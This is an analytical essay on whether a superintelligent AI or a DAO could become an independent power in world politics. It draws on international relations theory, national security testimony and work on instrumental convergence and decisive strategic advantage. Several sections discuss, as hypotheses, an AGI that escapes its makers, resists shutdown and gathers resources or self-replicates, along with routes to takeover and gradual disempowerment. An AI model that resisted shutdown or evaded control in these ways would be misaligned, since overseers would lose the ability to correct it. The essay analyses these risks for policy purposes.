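# Could a superintelligent AI or a decentralised autonomous organisation become an independent power in world politics?

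## What it would mean for an AI or a DAO to act independently

States are the main participants in world politics, but oil companies, insurgent movements, aid charities and United Nations agencies also take part. All of these consist of people. Two technologies have raised the question of whether every participant must. One is artificial intelligence that can carry out long pieces of work by itself, and the other is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules and funds sit in computer programs on a shared public record. If either of them, or the two combined, could hold money, make decisions and pursue aims without human control, it might alter the balance of power, which is the distribution of military, economic and political capability among the participants. Whether that could happen depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "independent" is intended.

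### AI agents and superintelligence

A simple chatbot answers a question and stops. An AI agent takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, checking the results as it goes, with little human direction. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for governing such systems, gives the example of a user who would once have asked for an analysis of one dataset and now asks for a market analysis report. The agent finds and analyses the data, draws the charts, and writes and revises the text. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, they differ from chatbots because they keep a memory from one interaction to the next, make plans of several steps, use outside tools and services, and act without asking permission each time. *ASTELD* places its case study, an agent named OpenClaw, on the fourth of five levels of autonomy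 because it can handle a complex goal from start to finish. The fifth level is for agents with no human oversight.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises the system's control over how it does the task. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" makes a human principal part of the definition. An agent that worked on nobody's behalf, and earned or otherwise obtained what it needed to keep running without a human operator, would go beyond that definition. Some authors call this a "sovereign" agent, but "self-sustaining agent" is a plainer term.

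Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess engine beats every human only at chess, whereas a superintelligence would have a similar lead in programming, chemistry, persuasion and military planning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, requiring human-level or better performance across a wide range of tasks. To show US senators the stakes, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked them to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans.

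Ability and agency are separate properties. A superintelligence that only answered questions would not be an agent, while an agent with limited ability might run unattended for months.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and DAOs

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, with no central administrator. The computers follow a fixed procedure to agree on each new entry, and in practice nobody can alter an entry once it has been added. Bitcoin's blockchain, for example, records how many coins each address holds, without a bank keeping the accounts.

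Some blockchains can also store programs called smart contracts, which run as written when their conditions are met. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a study for the British government, summarises the logic as "if X occurs, then execute step Y". Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, an early guide to the vocabulary by a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gives the example of a client who wants to pay $500 for a website. The client puts the money into the contract, which locks it. The builder finishes and sends a message asking for payment. If the client agrees, the program releases the funds. If the client disputes the work, then after seven days a judge named in the contract decides who gets the money. The program can hold and move money without anyone's help, but it cannot assess the quality of a website, so a person has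 to do that.

A DAO is an organisation built out of such programs. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines it as a blockchain-based system that lets people coordinate and govern themselves through self-executing rules, without central control. The first to attract wide attention was a short-lived venture capital fund, confusingly named TheDAO, which raised about $150 million from 11,000 investors in 2016. The Law Commission found the label applied to organisations ranging from a small group of artists to a lending platform with more than 100,000 token holders.

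Most DAOs make decisions by voting with those tokens. A governance token is a digital asset that carries a vote, so people with more tokens usually have more votes. One holder makes a proposal, such as a grant from the treasury or a change to the rules, and the others vote on it. In some DAOs the program then carries out the result automatically. In others the vote takes place on a message board and a developer then has to update the code, which leaves the developer some room to refuse.

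### Two meanings of "autonomous"

"Autonomous" means something different for a DAO than for an AI. A DAO is autonomous in that its rules execute themselves. Smart contracts, which encode those rules, have long been compared to vending machines. A vending machine takes a coin and hands over the goods without a shopkeeper, but it does not decide what to sell. Anyone who can read a smart contract's code can, at least in principle, work out what it will do with a given input. An AI agent's instructions determine far less of what it does, because they give it a goal and it chooses the steps.

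Even when applied only to DAOs, "autonomous" has more than one meaning. The Law Commission distinguishes code that runs automatically from an older ambition for the organisation to exist beyond the reach of outside law. Hassan and De Filippi describe an unsettled dispute over whether a DAO must run without any human intervention or whether it is enough that no small group can control it. Under the stricter definition, hardly any DAOs exist. According to the Law Commission, most organisations that use the name are neither fully autonomous nor fully decentralised, and the original developers often keep considerable influence.

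Buterin distinguished DAOs from AI early on. He described an AI as completely autonomous, while a DAO has "automation at the center, humans at the edges" and needs a great deal of work from people who interact by its rules. He admitted that it is hard to tell whether a DAO or the humans around it make the decisions, since people who control all the information that reaches a decision-maker might as well be making the decision. He proposed collusion as the test. It counts as a fault when participants in a DAO band together to steer it, whereas an ordinary organisation is meant to work that way.

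Bitcoin failed this test of independence at least once. In 2013 two versions of its software disagreed about whether a block of transactions was valid, and the record split in two. The handful of people who ran the large mining pools, which supply the computing power that extends the record, met in an online chat and agreed to back the version that suited most users. Six hours later their branch had overtaken the other. Most users accepted this as legitimate, and Buterin concluded that on that occasion Bitcoin had been an organisation run by its members.

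### What counts as an actor in world politics

An actor here is an entity that pursues aims in world politics and whose choices states must take into account. There is a long theoretical literature on what gives something the capacity to act, but the everyday cases are clear enough. The National Intelligence Council's *Non-State Actors Playing Greater Roles in Governance and International Affairs* (2023), an assessment by the body that does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, covers entities that wield economic, political or social power across borders without the rights of sovereign states. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, works in more than 70 countries on nearly $2 billion a year. The Russian mercenary company Wagner fought in Ukraine, sold its services to governments in Africa and then mounted an armed rebellion at home. Even a small group can be an actor.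 Bellingcat, an investigative group with about 18 professional staff and a network of volunteers, does work that once only state intelligence services could afford.

International organisations are a less obvious case, because states create and fund them. The World Health Organization, for example, can look like just a forum for its members. Urbanski notes in *An Investigation of the Theoretical Dimension of Actorness* that scholars who ask whether such a body is an actor in its own right look at variables such as its autonomy, authority, cohesion and resources. Cohesion matters particularly for DAOs. The hacker collective Anonymous has no centre, and people acting under its name have sometimes carried out attacks in support of contradictory goals. Such attacks can harm a state, but the state has nobody to bargain with.

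The National Intelligence Council sorts non-state actors into seven types, from local governments to "super-empowered individuals" such as business moguls and celebrities. None of the seven is a machine, and the Council describes AI as a tool that makes human groups more capable. The Council also judged that non-state actors were unlikely to eclipse states in the foreseeable future, because their influence tends to be narrow and they still operate under laws that states make.

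### Four tests of independence

"Independent" can be broken into four questions about any entity:

1. Does it decide without human approval?
2. Does it pay for its own running?
3. Can it own property and make contracts?
4. Do states have to reckon with it?

A multinational chain of stores with branches in thirty countries shows how the tests work. It fails the first test if the test is strict, because when the company decides to leave a market, the decision is a vote by directors whom shareholders chose. No government had to approve the vote, so the company has some independence from states, but it has none from human beings. It passes the second test because its sales cover the wages and the rent. It passes the third because it has legal personality, which means the law treats it as a person able, as the Law Commission puts it, to hold property, enter contracts, and sue and be sued in its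 own name. It partly passes the fourth. Governments court its investment and worry when it threatens to leave, and some steal from multinationals. The National Intelligence Council reports that China took hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from them. But governments can also tax the company, regulate it and shut its branches.

So the most powerful private organisations in the world do well on three of the tests but fail the first. Failing it also keeps them answerable, because when a company commits an offence that requires intent, a court can look for the person whose state of mind counts as the company's, perhaps a senior manager. An entity that passed the first test would have no such person.

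Other cases also pass some of the tests and fail others. At its height in 2014, the armed group ISIS forced dozens of governments to respond to it, though it had no legal standing to own anything. A computer virus spreads without human approval and needs no income because it runs on other people's machines. But it makes no real choices, and states treat it as a hazard.

Applying the first test to AI requires distinguishing what a system can do alone from what its owner allows it to do alone, which is the main point of *Separating Capability from Permission*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can make the same agent, with the same model and tools, wait for its user at every step or hardly at all. Most of the autonomy that agents have today exists because their owners have turned approvals off, and the owners can turn them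 on again. A much harder version of the test is whether any human who decided to restore control could still do so.

Buterin's thought experiment for the second test is a program that sells cloud computing from a single rented server. When profits allow, it rents a second server, installs a copy of itself there and carries on. The simplest version can deal only with a few hosting companies that its makers listed in advance. A more advanced version finds new hosts through a search engine, and the next rewrites its own software. The last stage before general intelligence can discover and enter new industries. Buterin thought such agents were among the hardest things to build, because their environment is hostile as well as complicated. For example, a dishonest host could find the copies on its machines and replace them with ones that cheat.

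### Three candidates

Put together, these pieces give three kinds of entity that might become an independent power, and they are easy to confuse.

One is an AI acting alone, with no members or shareholders, on computers that it rents or has broken into. Mitre described something like this to the Senate, an AGI with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box", act across the internet and resist being switched off. Such a system would pass the hard version of the first test. It is more likely to be weak on money and property, and it would depend on machines that belong to somebody else.

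A DAO steered by human token holders is different because people make its decisions. It therefore fails the first test, as the chain of stores does, despite being called autonomous. Its relation to governments is new, and any independence it has is independence from states. Its members may be anonymous and scattered over the world, and it may have no head office, so officials may struggle to find anyone to put pressure on.

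The remaining candidate is a DAO whose decisions an AI makes. The smart contracts provide a treasury that needs no bank account, though controlling a treasury in code is not the same as owning it in law. The AI provides the judgement that a fixed program cannot. The step from a human-run DAO to this one may be small. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (January 2026) reported Buterin's view that token voting is inefficient and open to capture, along with the suggestion that AI could relieve voters of decision fatigue. The voter still decides if an AI tool only summarises proposals, and more or less decides if the tool votes as instructed. Once the tool votes as it judges best and its owner has stopped looking, the AI is deciding, though nothing in the DAO's code has changed. Outsiders might not notice, because a vote from an anonymous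 address looks the same whoever casts it.

### Two claims

People who say that AI will upset the balance of power may mean that AI gives power to whoever owns it. A state or company with better AI would then gain on its rivals, and humans would still hold power, though perhaps different humans. They may instead mean that an AI, or a DAO, could itself come to hold power.

Mitre lists "systemic shifts" and "artificial entities" as separate national security problems. In the first, states that make better use of AGI gain influence over those that do not. In the second, an AGI has enough autonomy to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". This is the only one of the five problems on the list that concerns the machine as a power in its own right. The other three are a sudden decisive weapon, amateurs who get expert help with dangerous weapons, and an unstable race between nations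 and companies. Like systemic shifts, they concern what humans do with the technology or in pursuit of it. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, make a similar division between preserving meaningful human agency alongside AI and maintaining stability among competing actors.

Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. If an AI broke into a rival's military networks on a general's orders, it could shift the balance of power considerably without passing any of the four tests. If an agent with no operator earned enough from odd jobs online to pay for its own server, it would pass the second test, and probably the first, but this need not affect relations between states. The two claims are still connected, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to remove human approvals, which take time. Each approval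 it removes to gain power over its rivals also brings its own system closer to passing the first test.

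## Arguments from international relations theory

International relations scholars have already debated whether something states created could become an actor in its own right. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, recounts the dispute over intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations. Two leading schools of thought treated these bodies as instruments that states use, or as settings in which states pursue their interests. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore observed in 1999 that such theories gave the organisations "no ontological independence", meaning no existence apart from their member states. A growing number of scholars now accept that some of these organisations act independently. AI could likewise be treated as an instrument or an actor, but unlike the United Nations it has no human staff.

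### AI as a tool of states

Much of the strategic writing on AI treats it as an instrument. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to enabling technologies such as the combustion engine and electricity rather than to a particular weapon. An engine can power a tractor, a tank or a bomber, and the advantage goes to whoever uses it well. Mitre draws a similar lesson from military history, which suggests that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than inventing it first.

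*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, sorts the effects of AI by the functions of statecraft that it helps or threatens: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its surroundings and adapt to them. In every case, the party that gains or loses is a state. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds that companies play a noticeable part in negotiations over AI rules but that states remain the ultimate authority. It leaves open whether companies competing for the AI market could build a lasting framework of cooperation of their own.

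The tool view allows for AI to change a great deal, as electricity did, but it implies that any shift in power would be from some people to others. The view would be wrong if a system came to pursue aims that its owners had not set or could not revoke. The 2018 article was mainly about "advanced, narrow applications", so its comparison with electricity may suit a program that reads satellite photographs but not an agent that plans its own work.

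### AI as a set of independent entities

The best-known statement of the other view is *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and two former technology executives, Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. The article begins from the balance of power, the long-standing practice of preventing any state from gaining absolute mastery over the others. It argues that countries can expect some stability from shared norms as long as the major actors are human, even if they have AI advisers. But if AI becomes "a practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities", the balance would give way to "a new, uncharted disequilibrium".

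Kissinger and colleagues argue that the old order held partly because of the "inherent equality of the players". This makes better sense as equality of kind than of strength, since Luxembourg and the United States have never been equally strong. Human leaders can all feel fear, and they all tire of losses. Kissinger and colleagues write that the side that first finds the pain of battle intolerable usually loses, and that awareness of one's own weaknesses has encouraged restraint. They cannot say what would restrain a machine that felt no pain. It might keep fighting whatever its losses, much as a chess program that had never learned the rule for ending a game might play on to the last pawn.

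They also consider the opposite possibility, that machines might never go to war because they have no notion of honour or triumph, and might instead settle disputes by transferring carefully calculated slices of territory. "Disequilibrium" therefore means that states would lose the shared human motives they use to predict one another, whether or not machines turn to conquest.

This is a serious point, because deterrence works by threatening something the other side values, but it may be overstated. An AI without feelings would still need working computers to achieve anything, and the same article suggests that AI might fight over data centres even if it did not care about land. States could threaten those computers, so balancing might continue with different stakes.

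The paper's example of severe asymmetry has a bigger problem. It describes some states adopting the best AI more readily than others, which treats AI as a tool. The paper then groups "a highly AI-enabled state" with "AI itself" as opponents that humans might face, but evidence that a well-equipped state can overwhelm a poorly equipped one does not show that AI could be a party to the conflict.

The article comes closest to discussing DAOs in its scenario of small "gangs or tribes" armed with freely available AI. Groups that reject established authority in favour of decentralised finance, communication and governance might be able to provide for and defend themselves, within limits. Such groups would be independent of governments but, like a DAO steered by its token holders, would still depend on people.

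Kissinger and colleagues do not explain how an AI would become independent in practice, but Mitre's "artificial entities" problem, in which an AGI escapes its makers' control, offers a mechanism. His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The escaped AGI may be misaligned, meaning that it operates in ways its designers did not intend. Being switched off would prevent it from reaching its objective, so it would have an incentive to resist even if it were neither ambitious nor hostile.

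Mitre presents this as a possibility that defence planners should prepare for, not as a forecast. RAND has also rehearsed it in exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes. Mitre has also warned that progress on one of his five problems could make another worse. For example, a government that slowed its own programme to keep its systems under control might have more reason to fear that a rival would reach a decisive weapon first.

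### What a moral agent needs

Erskine sets a demanding test for whether an AI that escaped in this way would be acting or would be a malfunctioning tool. She asks what would make a machine a moral agent, meaning an entity that can have duties and deserve blame. A moral agent, whether or not it behaves well, can deliberate, understand what it is doing and what will probably follow, evaluate its reasons, and act on the result. Most adults can do this, unlike small children. But adults qualify despite limited knowledge and unreliable reasoning, as Erskine notes, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, so the threshold must be fairly modest.

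Organisations can meet it as well. Erskine requires an organisation to have:

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a policy some or all members did not favour, and that lets it reflect on its reasons
- a way of turning decisions into action
- an identity that lasts over time
- a conception of itself as a unit.

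Most states qualify, as do multinational companies, non-governmental organisations and, at least some of the time, intergovernmental organisations. The category is useful in cases such as war. Individual soldiers and ministers are responsible for what they do, but none of them can wage a war alone, so a theory under which only individuals could be blamed would leave out part of what happened.

A DAO meets these criteria reasonably well. It outlasts any individual token holder, its votes bind the members who opposed the result, and in some cases its code carries out the decision. It is less clear that a DAO can reflect, because a token vote records how much support a proposal has but not the reasons for it. A DAO whose members argue over proposals in a forum and revisit their earlier mistakes would have a better claim to reflection, and would then be the same sort of agent as a company.

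An AI has no members, so any deliberating it does must be its own. Erskine argues that the obstacle to its being a moral agent is autonomy, not consciousness, since states are not conscious either. The Phalanx, a naval weapon system, can find a target, track it, fire and check whether it destroyed it, without human intervention. Erskine calls this autonomy "in a very weak sense", because the system only reacts. A moral agent needs what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to examine and revise the code it started with, so that it could have chosen otherwise for its own reasons. Until an AI can do this, its plans belong to the people who built and operate it.

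She distinguishes this kind of autonomy from freedom. A soldier who shoots a civilian because someone is holding a gun to her head lacks freedom, and others may excuse her, but she can still reflect on what she is doing. The Phalanx, by contrast, operates without restraint once it is switched on but cannot reflect on what it does. Removing human approvals from a system gives it more freedom in this sense but does not make it more autonomous.

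It is hard to say when a reason has become the machine's own. Later versions of Buterin's imagined hosting program can revise their own code, as Erskine requires. But if every revision serves the profit motive that the program's maker installed, it is not obvious that any of its reasons are its own. Humans did not choose their first values either. Erskine does not try to settle whether a machine could ever meet this standard, and says that respected computer scientists and philosophers disagree about it. She judged AI systems to be "tools" in 2024, and her examples were ChatGPT and an armed robotic sentry tested on the border between the two Koreas. Later systems need to be checked against the same standard.

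Moral agency also requires more than being an actor in world politics does. Mitre's escaped AGI might be following an objective that it could not examine. Erskine would then have no grounds for blaming it, but governments would still have to deal with it. Her own worry is that people who credit existing machines with responsibility may stop holding the officers and governments that use them responsible.

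She adds that sanctions on a country hurt its population, which limits what other states may decently do to it. A machine agent would contain no people, so states could dismantle it without that restraint. Doing so would harm only those who relied on its services, such as an elderly person with a robot carer.

### The functional argument

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) concludes that some AI systems are already actors, based on how people treat them in practice rather than on questions of mind or morality. Individuals and public authorities bargained with companies and states, regulated them and held them to account without first establishing that they had minds, and the law followed. From this, the paper derives the criterion that an entity functions as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, when they treat its outputs as decisions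 that need a response, and when they cannot easily bypass or override it.

They argue that certain AI systems meet this standard and form a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. For example, banks freeze accounts because fraud-detection systems flagged them, police forces plan their work around predicted risk scores, and millions of drivers change their routes when navigation software recommends it. Operators often cannot fully explain such systems' outputs, and organisations rebuild their procedures around the systems until removing them would be very disruptive.

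Large effects alone do not make something an actor under this criterion. The COVID-19 pandemic led governments to close borders and rewrite budgets, and no government could avoid it, but the virus does not qualify because it produces nothing that people treat as a decision. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues explicitly distinguish AI systems from markets. A price fall can bring down a government, but a market is only the combined behaviour of many participants and cannot itself initiate a decision or answer for one. An AI system has identifiable boundaries and discrete outputs, and people can regulate it or contest what it does.

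A traffic light is a harder case for this criterion than a pandemic. Drivers arrange their behaviour around it, treat red as a decision that needs a response, and cannot easily override it. It has clear boundaries and discrete outputs, and a resident can complain about a particular light. It seems to meet the whole criterion, but everyone understands that the actor is the highway authority. The fraud-detection system is similar. The customer cannot override it, but the bank can, and a customer who wants the account back appeals to the bank.

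The paper does not give universities, charities or international bodies a category of their own. It assigns each one to an existing actor according to factors such as who funds it and to whom it answers, so a state-funded laboratory may count as an extension of the state. By the same rule, an AI program that a bank pays for and supervises would be an extension of the bank. To count as a fourth actor, an AI would need resources and lines of accountability separate from its owner's, and the paper's examples do not show an AI that has them.

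People's responses to a machine are also uncertain evidence of what it is. Erskine retells the story of a many-legged robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared landmines by treading on them. It lost a leg with each explosion and kept going. When it was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it. He responded to the robot much as he might to a wounded soldier, but he was mistaken about what it was.

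Defenders of the functional argument can fairly reply that states and firms are also actors only because of the functions they perform. France has no brain, so if performing the right functions does not make an AI an actor, it does not make France one either, and the study of international relations loses its main actors. This reply defeats the claim that an actor must be conscious. Erskine objects to theories that defend the agency of states by making them resemble human beings. She criticises, among others, Alexander Wendt, who wrote that "states are people too" and later worried that a state without collective consciousness would be only a truncated kind of person.

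But France can also receive a threat, consider it and change course. It can keep a promise for thirty years, through several changes of government. Other states negotiate with France itself, whereas a person with a complaint about a fraud detector negotiates with its owner. Both sides in this dispute define actors by what they do, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues look mainly at an entity's effects on others, while Erskine looks at how it reaches its decisions. For world politics, something closer to Erskine's approach seems right, because threats and bargains work only on an entity that can adjust its choices in response. The comparison with a traffic light would not apply to an AI agent that negotiated on its own behalf and changed its terms under pressure from a government.

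The *Digital Gorilla* paper also has a narrower purpose than its central claim suggests. It uses the idea that AI is an actor as a diagnostic frame, to help liberal democracies with market economies design checks and balances. A system that shapes who gets a loan or a job interview could be an actor in that sense without having any dealings with a foreign government.

### Technology companies as a precedent

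Companies are a more concrete precedent, because some already affect wars despite having no territory or army. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that a few very large technology companies had taken enough control over societies, economies and national security to behave like sovereigns. He suggested in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that this could end the system of territorial states, usually dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

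Bremmer's main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. According to Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), Ukraine asked months later for coverage to be extended to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Someone with no formal role in government had made a decision that would normally belong to a president or a defence minister.

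In a column excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), the Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt wrote that "the smart money would be on states". He noted that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because national groups still want the security and autonomy that self-government brings.

By 2025 Bremmer's view had become more mixed. He described a hybrid world in which powerful companies were intertwined with government in the United States, while companies in China served the ruling party. The United States had banned exports of advanced chips and blacklisted Chinese firms, and China had brought its technology sector under control. Some American technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state now wanted to capture it, partly because frontier technologies could not grow without government support.

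Events in 2026 gave some support to Walt's bet, suggesting that companies can refuse governments but that governments can penalise them for it. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes the Trump administration's earlier approach as laissez-faire, meant to ensure that private American firms built the most powerful AI. But on 27 February the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* interprets this as the state capturing a firm whose technology had become critical. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that in June the government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.

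All of this is evidence that AI and other technologies shift power between companies and states, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could hold power itself. Musk made the decision about Crimea, and the Pentagon knew to contact him. The precedent does show that states may have to reckon with an entity that has no land or soldiers. But SpaceX had leverage because it owned something Ukraine needed, and an AI that owned nothing would lack that advantage. It would also lack the headquarters, executives and government contracts that governments use to put pressure on a company.

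### Which tests the arguments rely on

These writers often seem to disagree when they are only applying different tests of independence. The table shows which tests matter most in each case.

| Source | Who or what holds power | Tests that the argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and colleagues | AI systems that are "practically independent" | Decides without human approval; states must reckon with it |
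| Mitre | An AGI beyond its makers' control | Decides without human approval, even when people try to stop it; states must reckon with it |
| Erskine | People and institutions, and perhaps machines in future | Decides without human approval, with the added demand that its reasons be its own |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Certain AI systems already in use | Others must reckon with it, whether or not they are states |
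| Bremmer | Technology companies and their leaders | Pays for its own running; states must reckon with it |

Only Bremmer's argument depends on the holder of power having money, and he is writing about companies. None of the arguments about AI itself depends on whether the system could pay for its electricity or own the machines it runs on. Theorists who focus on states have little reason to raise these questions, since a state taxes its population and makes its own property law. The questions are pressing for an AI, which could meet all of Erskine's criteria for moral agency and still stop running because nobody paid for its hosting.

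Conceptual argument can establish what would count as an independent actor and expose bad arguments on either side, but it cannot establish that such an actor will appear. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes its claim about disequilibrium conditional, and reasoning about the balance of power cannot show that the condition will be met. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal writes that AI's geopolitical influence depends on the technology's trajectory. Many leaders of the top AI companies expect models to keep improving at predictable rates as developers add computing power and data. If they are right, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years.

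## Arguments that a superintelligence could overturn the balance of power

Segal's three to five years is an estimate of when superintelligence might arrive, and a date alone does not settle whether states could hold their own against it. The argument that they could not has several authors, each of whom supplied a piece. Put together, it has four premises:

1. An AI becomes better than any state at the work that decides contests between states, such as designing weapons, breaking into networks and planning campaigns.
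2. The AI has aims of its own, which nobody can reset.
3. Whatever those aims are, they give it a reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown.
4. Its lead grows until no coalition of rivals could contain it.

A government with an obedient AI could reach the same dominant position without the premises about aims and resources.

### Why a machine would gather resources

The premise about resources seems the oddest of the four, since a machine has no inherited desire for territory. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Very different final goals share many instrumental goals.

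Suppose an AI's only goal is to forecast rainfall over the Indian Ocean as accurately as possible. More computers and sensors would improve its forecasts, and both cost money. It could make no forecasts if it were shut down, and it would forecast worse if someone gave it a different goal. It therefore has reasons to acquire wealth, keep running and prevent programmers from changing its goal. An AI designed for chess or cancer research would have almost the same reasons, and the same logic applies to Mitre's escaped AGI.

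Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports the premise about aims. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could pursue something that nobody would want. The thesis implies that bad aims are possible, but how likely they are depends on how developers train their systems.

The resource argument also has limits, because a particular system may not do everything that would be useful for its goal. An AI that has to book one flight and then stop gains almost nothing from a second data centre. For an AI weaker than the states around it, buying computers may also be the safest way to get them. An AI with open-ended goals therefore has a motive to compete with states, but that motive leads to conquest only if conquest looks easy and low-risk. Only tests of real agents can settle whether systems trained on human writing and human feedback reason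 like this at all.

### When a lead becomes decisive

The argument depends most on the premise about the lead. Without it, an ambitious superintelligence would be one power among many, and states with their own AI systems could combine against it, as states have combined against ambitious countries. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" the standard name for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

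IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from an AI policy institute, points out that the balance of power depends on the gap in capability between rivals, not simply on whether one of them has reached superintelligence. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably remain a great power, even if the United States reached a milestone a week earlier.

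The usual account of how the gap could widen is that AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous, rather than AI-assisted, AI research and development. They were answering Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had doubted that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since the two were probably only months apart.

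A gap of only months between two countries might not be reassuring. Suppose one country starts a recursion three months before the other, and its research then runs ten times faster. By the time the follower starts, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old rate, so the gap in capability is more like that between AI systems two and a half years apart. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and the result assumes that the follower cannot steal or copy what the leader has found.

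*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models whether a leading economy pulls away from a follower or the follower catches up. It tracks the gaps between the two in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. Each gap tends to shrink because the follower imitates and invests. But the gaps also reinforce one another, because better AI encourages wider use, which yields experience that improves the AI.

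If only the quality and usage gaps are considered, the lead fades when the product of the two catching-up rates exceeds the product of the two feedbacks, and keeps growing when it is smaller. In the "scaling wall", one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the catching-up rates are both 0.25 a year and the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1. The products are 0.0625 and 0.005, so the follower draws level. In the "development flywheel" case, the catching-up rates are both 0.2 and the feedbacks are both 0.9. The products are 0.04 and 0.81, so the lead keeps growing. The AI in this second case is only about as productive as a human worker and does not improve itself, so a decisive lead does not require an intelligence explosion.

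An intelligence explosion would make divergence even easier, because the gap in AI quality would grow by itself. Sytsma's highest rate for this growth is about 0.5 a year. It combines an estimate that automated research would make software progress about four times faster with an assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed after rivals had copied what they could. The result depends heavily on that assumption, since the extra growth in the gap would be zero if rivals could copy everything.

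Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying parameters. In some, the follower caught up, and in others the leader's advantage grew into extreme dominance. Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by acting early than by acting once the gap is wide. But the model assumes that AGI can do any human job and that its owners stay in control of it. It is therefore evidence about how one country might dominate another, and it doesn't cover the possibility of an AI dominating both.

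Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could quickly develop "superweapons", perhaps including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. They think the speed at which that state could field new weapons would matter more than any one weapon. The step from research to deployed weapons is the least tested part of the argument. Missile interceptors must be built and tested, and faster design does not by itself speed up factories or test ranges. Cyberweapons are a better example for their argument, since they are software and need no factory.

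### Three routes to a loss of power

The three routes by which states or people might lose power to AI rely on different premises.

On the first route, an AI acts for itself. This route needs all four premises, and it is the only one on which a single machine becomes a power in its own right. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes something like this, with AI-enabled machines as "another set of actors" with whom nation-states will have to work. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion is also a plausible way to lose control, because AI systems would be designing their successors too fast for people to have much chance to check the work. A project that some government or company had started in order to get ahead would then accidentally produce an AI that meets the first of the four tests of independence, deciding without human approval.

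A state or company might instead use AI to dominate everyone else. This would require highly capable AI and a lead over rivals, but not an AI with aims of its own. Power could become more unequal than at any time in modern history, though people would still hold it. A small country might be little better off taking orders from a foreign government than from a machine, but the difference would affect what it could do next, because a government has citizens, factions, and elections or successions, any of which may one day change its policy.

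*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route in which no AI seizes power. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests as well as they have in large part because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have to keep people at least somewhat content. That need weakens as AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each role. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to care what its citizens thought, much like some governments that now rely on oil revenue.

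Each step in a gradual hand-over of decisions to AI looks sensible to the people who take it. A bank lets an AI approve loans because the AI makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry lets one draft its regulations because a rival ministry already does. Institutions that refuse fall behind their rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, since firms that no longer depend on workers can use their money to influence laws and the media. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also treats a gradual hand-over of decisions as a way to lose control.

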